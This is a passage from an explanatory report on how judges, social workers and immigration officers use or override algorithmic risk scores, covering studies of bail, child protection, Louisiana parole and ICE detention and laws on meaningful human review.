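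The people the judges jailed seem to have been less risky, on average, than the people they released. Among those released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, about 15 for every 100 defendants instead of about 13, because more people would have been free.

### What the better judges did differently

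Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The second group is larger than the 10% and may include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm, so the comparison probably understates the differences between better and worse judges.

The better judges rejected recommendations about as often as the others, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm already used. They had no more experience, and neither party affiliation nor a law degree made a clear difference. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

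The groups differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact did much to predict risk. They were also more willing to release people whose files contained a real sign of risk, such as a charge of violence against an adult.

The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

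The weaker judges set money bail more often, while the better ones preferred conditions such as drug treatment, supervision or an order to stay away from the victim. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less to demographic facts such as race.

Some of the better judges' success may come from these conditions rather than from better predictions. If a judge orders a drug programme that keeps a defendant out of trouble, she will appear to have predicted his behaviour well. That would still be a good reason to let her decide, but training her colleagues to predict better might not reproduce her results.

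The researchers also tested whether the weaker judges were pursuing other aims. They repeated the analysis for missed hearings alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, then with each offence weighted by its cost to society, and got similar results each time. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the others' mistakes.

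A more important limit is that these judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, without speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. So the study is strong evidence against overrides that a judge makes alone from a file, but much weaker evidence about a commissioner who changes his mind because a public defender has just explained that her client was in hospital.

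### Child-protection workers who resisted wrong scores

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had more information. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. She hears the caller's account and can look up the family's records. From August 2016 she also saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and she needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

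The county later discovered that some of the software's database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen scores that were too high or too low. It would be unethical to give workers false scores about endangered children as an experiment, but this accident had much the same effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

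The workers took the tool's scores into account. After it was introduced, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more of the high-scoring ones. They also overrode the tool's "mandatory" label more often when it was a mistake, investigating 57% of the reports labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports labelled mandatory.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or offered services in more than half of the investigations in the first group and about 15% in the second, which suggests the workers picked out families who needed help.

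Scores that were too high produced no such clear pattern, except at the very top of the scale. That matters for bail, where a score that is too high can put someone in jail. More than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label still got an investigation. Judges may be more alert to this kind of mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to accept ones that were too low for violent offences.

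The workers may have acted on something alarming they heard on the telephone, without noticing that a score was wrong. This would still protect children, but only if the reviewer has information that doesn't come through the tool. Allegheny's workers could see the correct records even when the software misread them, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Workers hired later might rely on the tool more.

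### A trial of the whole arrangement

The Allegheny study can't show whether children were better off. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested this in another county through a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. Using the score was optional, but teams looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

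The researchers then followed the children through hospital records, which don't depend on what social workers decide to write down. Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower. The teams achieved this by sending more investigators to children who were being harmed and fewer to children in better health, not by investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores.

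Notes from the meetings suggest why. Because the score summarised a family's history, teams seem to have spent more of their discussion on what had changed, such as who was living in the home. A high score could mean that a family had a long record and that another visit would add little. The workers may have been asking where an investigation would help rather than who was most at risk. In bail decisions, too, the question of where intervention would help differs from the question of who poses the most risk.

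Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This is less certain than the hospital result, because the county couldn't let an algorithm decide by itself and the researchers had to estimate how it would have done. The trial also measures the effect of giving people a score rather than the effect of each override. The mid-Atlantic study instead compares judges who had a score with the score alone, so it can't show how the judges would have done without it.

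So the two studies are compatible, though they support different policies. The teams had a caller's fresh account, several people to discuss it and a tool that clearly lacked information they could supply, while the mid-Atlantic judges had a report and a few minutes to decide without discussion. These differences probably matter more than whether the reviewer is a judge or a social worker, but no trial has tested that directly.

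### Harsh overrides and racial gaps

Overrides can create a racial gap that the recommendations don't contain. New York's tool recommended own-recognizance release for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases with that recommendation, judges followed it for 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants.

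Goh and colleagues think much of this comes from counting the same facts twice. The tool already accounts for a defendant's criminal record and unstable housing, but judges seem to count these against the defendant again. When the researchers controlled for such facts, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9. The remaining gap could reflect bias, or something about the cases that isn't in the data.

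Albright found that recommendations of lenient bail in Kentucky widened the gap in bail terms between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Her earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, traced the growing gap to two patterns. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and among defendants with low or moderate scores, judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. A judge who treated everyone in her own courtroom alike could still contribute to the first pattern. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention in Kentucky, but she measured who stayed in jail, while Albright looked at the bail terms judges set.

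If uneven use of a tool widens racial gaps in detention, more consistent use might narrow them. A RAND study by Anwar and colleagues supports this, finding smaller gaps among judges who followed the tool more often. In the study, 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

The judges who followed the algorithm most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. The stricter judges therefore seem to have jailed many people through their overrides without preventing crime. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these judges could release more people with no effect on public safety. That inference is reasonable if the two groups of judges face similar defendants, but it is less secure for defendants whom even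 the most lenient judges would have jailed.

### What an agency would have to record

To learn whether overrides help, an agency needs to check whether judges chose better than the tool would have while releasing the same number of people. The misconduct rate among overrides isn't enough. In the mid-Atlantic city, people whom judges released against a recommendation to detain had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than people released as recommended. This doesn't show that releasing them was a mistake, since the tool had already rated them as riskier.

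To study overrides, an agency would have to keep the score and recommendation exactly as the reviewer saw them, along with the facts they were based on. Researchers could study Allegheny County's software fault only because they could compare the scores shown on screen with corrected ones. The agency should also log whether the reviewer opened the score. New York has no such record, so when a judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation, nobody knows whether the judge agreed with the tool or never looked at it.

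The reviewer should give a specific fact as the reason. If the commissioner releases our shoplifter against a recommendation of cash bail, a researcher can check "in hospital on the day of the missed hearing" but learns nothing from "judicial discretion." After a few hundred entries citing a hospital stay, the agency could see whether people with that excuse come back to court.

Besides the first order, the agency would need to record each person's days in jail, hearings and new arrests, and whether a defendant with cash bail paid it. It would also need each defendant's race, to find out whether reviewers use their discretion more generously for some racial groups than for others.

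To get around the selective labels problem, an agency must also record which reviewer decided each case and assign cases as close to randomly as it can, so that researchers can compare strict reviewers with lenient ones. A city with 62 judges can do this alone, but a county like Dane, where one commissioner heard most of the cases, would have to pool its records with other counties or randomly vary which cases come with a score.

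## Systems in which a score or a default settled who stayed locked up

Records of overrides are useful only where officials can and sometimes do depart from the score. Since August 2024, Louisiana law has barred its parole board from hearing prisoners with a moderate or high risk score. Immigration officers in New York kept the power to release people, but after 2017 they almost never used it. Both places have kept more people locked up, though the scores account for only part of the increase.

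### Louisiana's parole score

Louisiana's score comes from a tool called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that the plan was to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them counselling, therapy and job training.

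The state began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several. At first they seem to have helped some prisoners get out. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) describes Andrew Hundley, who was sentenced to life at 15 and won parole in 2016 partly because of a low score calculated for his hearing. The article also credits TIGER with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter in three years, although a 2017 law had made more people eligible for parole.

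According to the same article, TIGER is at least 80% accurate. For comparison, a prediction that nobody would return to prison would have been right about 58% of the time, since about 42% of people released in Louisiana went back within five years.

Under a 2024 law, only prisoners scored as low risk can get a parole hearing. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some weren't eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out large groups of prisoners automatically.

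TIGER counts mostly facts a prisoner can't change, such as his crimes, work history, age at first arrest and any earlier parole revocations. He gets no credit for anything he does in prison to rehabilitate himself.

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, officials told him his moderate score made him ineligible. He had violated an earlier parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score.

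Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar record, but his hearing was in 2021. The prison warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

Allen's success doesn't show that his score was wrong, because many people rated a moderate risk will stay out of trouble. But the board could judge at his hearing whether he was likely to be one of them, and it can no longer do that for Alexander.

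The law may also be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that make a sentence harsher after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the TIGER rule appears to do this, since courts and prisoners have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence. No court seems to have ruled on the argument yet.

### How many paroles the score prevented

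State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said he wanted to make the system more efficient. He claimed that prisoners with unrealistic petitions were holding up those who most deserved release. However, the board's reports show that the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

Louisiana paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month in the first months after the law took effect. Between August and mid-December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. But legislators had also made parole harder in other ways, by requiring three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one, and a unanimous panel vote for release. Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned against early release, has appointed five of the board's seven members.

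Figures in Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) make it possible to separate some of these causes.

| | Two years before Landry took office | His first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept approving 48% of applicants, the drop in hearings alone would have cut paroles from 858 to about 343. The lower approval rate accounts for the rest of the fall, to 185.

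TIGER is unlikely to explain the lower approval rate, because screening out people with higher scores should have left the board with applicants who were easier to approve. The unanimity rule and the new members are more likely causes. Two defence lawyers told ProPublica that what their clients achieve in prison no longer sways the board, which cares mainly about the crime and whether the victim objects. If they are right, the board might have denied Alexander parole even if he had been allowed a hearing.

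The score probably explains some of the drop in hearings, but so does the stricter disciplinary rule. The board's director, Francis Abbott, adds that many of the prisoners who became eligible under the 2017 law had already gone home. The published figures don't show how many people would have had a hearing if not for their score.

In the long run, a law that uses no algorithm could keep more people in prison than the TIGER rule. *An Act of Regression* (Sanders, 2024) describes a separate statute, passed the same year, that abolished discretionary parole. It applies to nearly everyone imprisoned for crimes committed after August 1, 2024, while the TIGER rule covers only the shrinking group of prisoners who can still apply for parole. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, predicts that the rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034, according to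 *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026).

### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

In 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help decide which migrants to hold during their deportation cases, but its officers made the final decision. The officials who introduced the RCA hoped ICE would detain fewer low-risk people. In *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) analysed 454,891 decisions from 2012 to 2016 and smaller sets of later records.

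The tool combined more than 100 facts from databases and an interview. It rated each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high, then recommended release, detention with bond or detention without bond. In some cases it left the choice to a supervisor. An officer who disagreed with the recommendation had to give reasons, and a supervisor made the final decision. ICE didn't share the ratings with the migrant, the migrant's lawyer or the immigration judge.

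ICE headquarters judged the tool partly by how often officers overrode it, and adjusted it to suit the officers. Koulish and Evans counted 19 changes to the algorithm between 2012 and 2016.

The version introduced in February 2015 gave 14 flight-risk points to anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after January 2014, and a total of nine counted as high risk. Each tie to the community, such as living with close family or having a spouse or child who was a US citizen, could remove only one point. At most five points could be removed this way, so a recent arrival with every possible tie would still have scored nine. The same version stopped recommending bond for anyone.

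| Final decision | July 2012 to December 2013 | January 2014 to January 2015 | February 2015 to October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Detained with bond | 16% | 14% | 3% |
| Detained without bond | 73% | 78% | 92% |

(Percentages are rounded.)

Officers could still set bond after February 2015, but they rarely did once the tool stopped suggesting it. Removing that suggestion seems to have affected their decisions, though part of the change may have occurred because the government had also begun to focus on recent border crossers, many of whom the law required ICE to detain.

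Officers were also harsh when they had no recommendation to follow. ICE had promised not to detain significant numbers of people with special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness or pregnancy. For most of these people, the tool made no recommendation and a supervisor decided. ICE detained 57% of the 21,674 vulnerable people who were not covered by the main mandatory-detention rule for those with criminal convictions, mostly without bond.

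ICE officers and headquarters both moved away from release in early 2017. In February, just after President Trump took office, supervisors overrode about 15% of the tool's recommendations for people rated a low danger to the public. By May they were overriding almost 40%. In June, ICE removed release from the tool's recommendations, and the override rate quickly fell.

ICE had changed the tool to recommend what many officers were already doing, so the low override rate after June does not by itself show that they were rubber-stamping it. But officers had accepted most of the tool's recommendations in May, so removing release from those recommendations probably led them to detain some people they would otherwise have let go.

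### New York before and after the settlement

The change was especially large at ICE's New York field office. Slate reports that the office chose release for about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and for 3% between June 2017 and September 2019. The Intercept, citing the same records, says the tool recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people in the first period and 97% in the second, so the 47% probably includes some people who were offered bond.

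ICE officers in New York could override the tool's new recommendations, but after 2017 they did so less than 1% of the time. The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a group of public defenders, sued ICE in February 2020 in *Velesaca v. Decker*. They said immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE had detained. Those judges held hearings, but migrants had no lawyer and no chance to submit evidence when ICE made its first decision. Detainees could wait weeks or months to see a judge.

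The case ended in a settlement in March 2022. The settlement was to last about three years, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* lists the settlement's terms. ICE had to consider release in every case the settlement covered, take disabilities into account, and consider what a person could afford when setting bond. Officers had to document each assessment and take training, and the plaintiffs' lawyers received regular reports.

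On paper, this included much of what people want from meaningful human review. But in 2025, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". The figures he relied on, reported by Newsday, cover all detainees regardless of risk.

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Less than 2% | 0.1% |
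| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Officers who judged each case on its merits would probably have found more than about one person in 80 who could safely go home or pay bond, though a low release rate doesn't prove that any particular decision was wrong. The earlier release rates didn't return under President Biden, who was in office for most of the last period.

Near the end of that period, between January 2024 and February 2025, the office released one person and made no offers of bond, by the plaintiffs' lawyers' count (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). Hellerstein ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply.

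It isn't clear whether ICE still uses the RCA. Koulish and Evans's data end in 2019, and the release figures in Hellerstein's ruling don't show whether officers had looked at a score. But the near-total detention after 2022 happened despite a court-approved duty to consider each person individually, so scrapping the tool probably would not have ended it.

### Detention without a bond hearing

In July 2025 the Trump administration adopted a policy that leaves officers and immigration judges much less discretion by denying bond hearings to people who entered the United States illegally, however long they have lived there. Earlier administrations typically let people without criminal records ask for bond if ICE had arrested them away from the border. Officers can still grant parole, a discretionary, temporary release, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory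 detention policy* (2026).

Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian, entered the US illegally about two decades ago, according to the authorities, and applied for asylum in 2016. ICE arrested him in September 2025. His lawyers say he has never faced a criminal charge, but an immigration judge decided that the law required his detention. Neither a risk score nor evidence that he was likely to attend his hearings would have changed that ruling.

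*ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants. By CBS News' count, nine federal appeals courts have rejected the policy and two have upheld it. On October 1, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to review it in Barbosa da Cunha's case. The government says a 1996 law requires detention, and complains of an "unworkable patchwork" in which some courts order bond hearings and others don't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026).

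For now, whether a person can ask for bond may depend on where ICE is holding him. If the government wins, the New York settlement would probably protect far fewer people, because it can't require officers to consider release where the law forbids it.

An older, narrower rule, which requires ICE to detain migrants with certain criminal convictions, gives some idea of how well a legal category matches risk. Koulish and Evans found that the RCA had rated 45% of the people detained under this rule as a high danger to the public, compared with 25% of those ICE had chosen to detain. But it also rated 48% of the first group as a low flight risk, meaning they seemed likely to come to their hearings, compared with 29% of the second. One of ICE's training examples was a person with a drug possession conviction whom the law required ICE to detain even though the RCA rated them a low danger.

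### A score for people under monitoring

ICE uses another score, the Hurricane Score, for migrants it has released but still monitors, for example through a phone app or an ankle tag. The score estimates how likely someone is to break off contact with the agency. ICE says the score only informs officers, who decide how closely to monitor each person. But ICE supervisors also had the final say over the RCA, so this assurance means little without figures on how often officers depart from the score and in which direction.

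Critics also object that a person's past monitoring feeds into the score. Someone who checks in weekly has about four times as many chances to miss an appointment as someone who checks in monthly. If missed appointments raise the score, and a higher score leads to stricter monitoring, two equally reliable people could get very different scores because an officer treated them differently at the start. ICE could reduce this problem by counting the share of appointments missed rather than the number, but a strict schedule could still make it harder to keep a job and attend every appointment.

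### Rules that can only release people

Louisiana could instead have used TIGER to release prisoners with low scores automatically, and still given everyone else, including Alexander, a hearing. That would have served McMath's stated aim better than the law he wrote, because the board would no longer have spent time on the easiest cases.

A rule like this avoids the most serious objections to automated detention. Nobody stays locked up because of a score alone, and anyone the rule doesn't release can still make their case to a person. The Partnership on AI also distinguished automatic release from automatic detention. The rule would also reduce the selective labels problem. If a court released everyone below a certain score, it could see how all of them behaved and check whether the threshold was sensible.

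Other objections would remain. A released person may hurt someone, and a victim loses the chance to speak at a parole hearing. More defendants may also miss court hearings, as happened after Kentucky introduced automatic release for low-level offences. A legislature that adopts such a rule has to decide how many missed hearings it will accept in return for jailing fewer people.

Racial disparities would persist under automatic release. If heavier policing gives Black defendants longer records, fewer of them will qualify and more will have to wait for a hearing. This is less harmful than automatic detention, but people can still lose their jobs after a few days in jail.

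The rule could also hurt the people it leaves out. Suppose Dane County automatically released everyone whose two scores were both below 5. Our shoplifter, who scored 5 for new arrests, would go before a commissioner who knew the rule had not released him. The commissioner might treat this as a warning, even though the rule was never meant to show that anyone should be detained. The county could tell commissioners to presume release in these cases too, or withhold the scores from them.

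Finally, the protection would depend on who could change the rule. If the RCA's release recommendations had been binding in early 2017, officers couldn't have overridden them, but headquarters could still have removed them, as it did that June. A release rule would be safer in a statute, which an agency can't rewrite by itself. Legislators could still repeal it, or use the same score to deny people a hearing, as Louisiana's did.

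## What the law counts as human review

ICE's New York officers made every detention decision themselves and almost never chose release. Many laws require a person to take part in decisions like these, but few explain how much the person has to do.

Suppose a bail judge can reject any of an algorithm's recommendations but approves 98% of them, spending less than a minute on each case. Whether her approval counts as human review depends on where she works and, in some places, on what she does before approving.

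### "Solely" automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when the person affected has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. If "solely" means that no person took part, a human signature on the algorithm's decision is enough to avoid Article 22.

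The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made this harder in December 2023 with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had turned down a woman after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the information it held on her and told it to erase data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the details secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

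The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank would lend. Otherwise the woman might never get an explanation, because the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

The ruling rests on a factual finding (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A court applying the ruling therefore has to look at what people do with a score as well as who signs the decision.

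The German finding of "almost all cases" was only about low scores, so it can't be compared with our judge's 98%, which covers every recommendation. The equivalent for bail is how often she jails someone when the tool recommends detention. Suppose she hears 1,000 cases, and the tool recommends release in 950 and detention in 50. She could reach 98% by following every recommendation to release and 30 of the 50 to detain, which means rejecting 40% of the recommendations to detain. The SCHUFA ruling is a much greater problem for a colleague who reaches 98% by following all 50 recommendations to detain and rejecting 20 to release.

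Even the colleague might have jailed the same 50 people without a score. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions often matched the PSA's recommendation when the commissioner had not seen it. The best evidence of reliance would be a comparison with cases the judge decided without the tool, but few courts have that comparison.

If the score did determine who went to jail, Article 22 would prohibit this unless an exception applied. A legislature could authorise it, as long as the law let defendants obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. But Article 22 doesn't specify how thorough that intervention must be, so a defendant might get a second review as quick as the first.

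The GDPR doesn't normally govern criminal cases. A parallel directive from 2016 covers police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Like the GDPR, it has a rule on "solely" automated decisions. It requires member states to prohibit those that harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides at least a right to human intervention.

The SCHUFA ruling interpreted only the GDPR. A defendant could argue that the same word should have the same meaning in the directive. The government could reply that the CJEU was worried about a score passing between two organisations, neither of which could explain the whole decision. A court that calculates its own scores can explain both the score and the decision.

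### The AI Act and the duty to be aware of bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025, regardless of who reviews the predictions. AI may still support a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

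It isn't clear how this would apply to bail. A tool that counts convictions uses objective facts, but those facts concern past crimes, and the score predicts a future one. A score that predicts only missed hearings would probably fall outside the ban, since it doesn't predict crime.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

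These duties don't yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as criminal justice.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act is wrong to give the duty to address automation bias to the provider, or at least to the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, time pressure and the work environment, which the deployer controls. If our judge approves recommendations in under a minute because she has 40 cases to hear, the company that made her tool can do little about it.

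They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only a duty to give notice. A company could put a warning about automation bias on the screen without changing the design. Such reminders made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator.

Laux and Ruschemeier would interpret the Act more strictly. They think a warning should count only if it works, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think deployers should share the duty, and that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people use AI.

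A stricter reading would still be hard to enforce. One decision can't show that a judge relied too much on a tool, so a court would need evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention, and our judge's record would give them plenty to examine. But to show that bias had led her to the wrong result, the experts would have to know the right result. Laux and Ruschemeier note that nothing outside the legal process can establish whether a judicial decision was correct.

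Providers could also encourage too much distrust of their tools. A company worried about liability might design its tool to emphasise doubts about every result, leading overseers to override it too often. In a bail court, judges might then jail people the tool had rightly recommended for release.

The Act may not cover simple bail tools. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI. A fixed table of points like the PSA might fall outside the definition too, although it can affect a defendant just as much as a more complex model.

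For tools that the Act does cover, complying with it wouldn't settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Our judge could be well trained and fully aware of automation bias while the score still determined nearly all her decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that such decisions could still count as automated.

### "Meaningful" involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules took full effect on February 5, 2026. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes these rules and a change to the rules on reusing data as together the UK's biggest departure from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

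The word "meaningful" should stop an agency from relying on a signature alone, but the Act doesn't define it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't mention how long the reviewer spent, what she knew or how often she disagreed.

Our judge's speed and approval rate would be evidence that her involvement wasn't meaningful, but they might not be enough to prove it. If she read the police statement in each case and thought about whether it fitted the score, a court could find her involvement meaningful. If she only looked at the recommendation, it probably shouldn't. A minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful involvement, so a future government could decide that a quick check is enough.

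The UK also made it less important whether a decision counts as automated. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions, with some exceptions, while the UK now permits most of them if people are told about the decision and can comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as race or health. None of the PSA's nine facts is in that category, so the UK's data protection rules would not prohibit solely automated decisions by a similar tool, though bail laws might.

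The police rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* use the same test of meaningful involvement but cover only decisions with adverse effects, so an automated detention would need safeguards but an automated release would not.

But the police can leave out these safeguards when necessary for certain reasons, such as protecting public security or avoiding harm to an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", and that person's involvement must be meaningful. The rules don't set a deadline in hours or days.

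The test is much easier to pass for intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a person no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. An intelligence officer with our judge's habits would pass, and so would one who never used the opportunity.

### Warnings and reasons in Wisconsin

American law on human review mostly concerns the judge's reasons. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerned sentencing rather than bail. Prosecutors said Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned it when he ruled out probation.

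Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a secret formula, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS shouldn't take his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, even if he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed them.

The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also ruled that the score can't be the deciding factor in whether to supervise someone in the community. Judges must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

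The court also required written warnings in any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. The warnings tell judges that:

- the company keeps its method secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

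If these rules applied to bail, our judge's approval rate wouldn't matter by itself. She would need to give reasons besides the score, such as a serious charge and a missed hearing in March. She could do that in under a minute, and she could pick facts that the score had already counted, so requiring independent reasons would do little. The trial judge in Loomis, for example, relied partly on the defendant's criminal history, which is also a large part of COMPAS.

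The ruling includes one useful benchmark from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tools don't take into account. Our judge disagrees in 2% of cases. The court said it expected judges to use similar discretion but didn't require any particular rate of disagreement.

Two justices wanted to clarify or add to the majority's rules. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction is sensible in principle, but it would be hard to tell from a transcript whether a judge had relied on the tool or only considered it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. A judge with only a minute per case would find that hard to do unless she read out the same paragraph every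 time.

Abrahamson also admitted that the justices didn't understand COMPAS well. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She thought the court was wrong to refuse a brief from the company that made COMPAS.

Slobogin, the law professor who defends well-designed risk tools, doubted that judges could follow the ruling. He said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal. This effect is hard to avoid when a court allows a judge to see a score but tells her not to let it determine the outcome.

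### Virginia's human decision-maker

Virginia passed a law in 2025 that covers bail. Its sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, told WVTF that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools" (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). The first version, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), would have required reviewers to document their reasons. A General Assembly committee replaced it with a shorter version, and the final law, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), differs from both.

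| | As introduced | Committee version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person must do | Review and approve the tool's output before anyone uses it | Make the final decision | Make the decision |
| Limit on the tool | Can't be relied on alone without documented review | Can't be the "sole basis" for a decision | No separate limit |
| Written record | The recommendation, and why the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected it | None | None |
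| Sentencing | Covered | Not listed | Covered |

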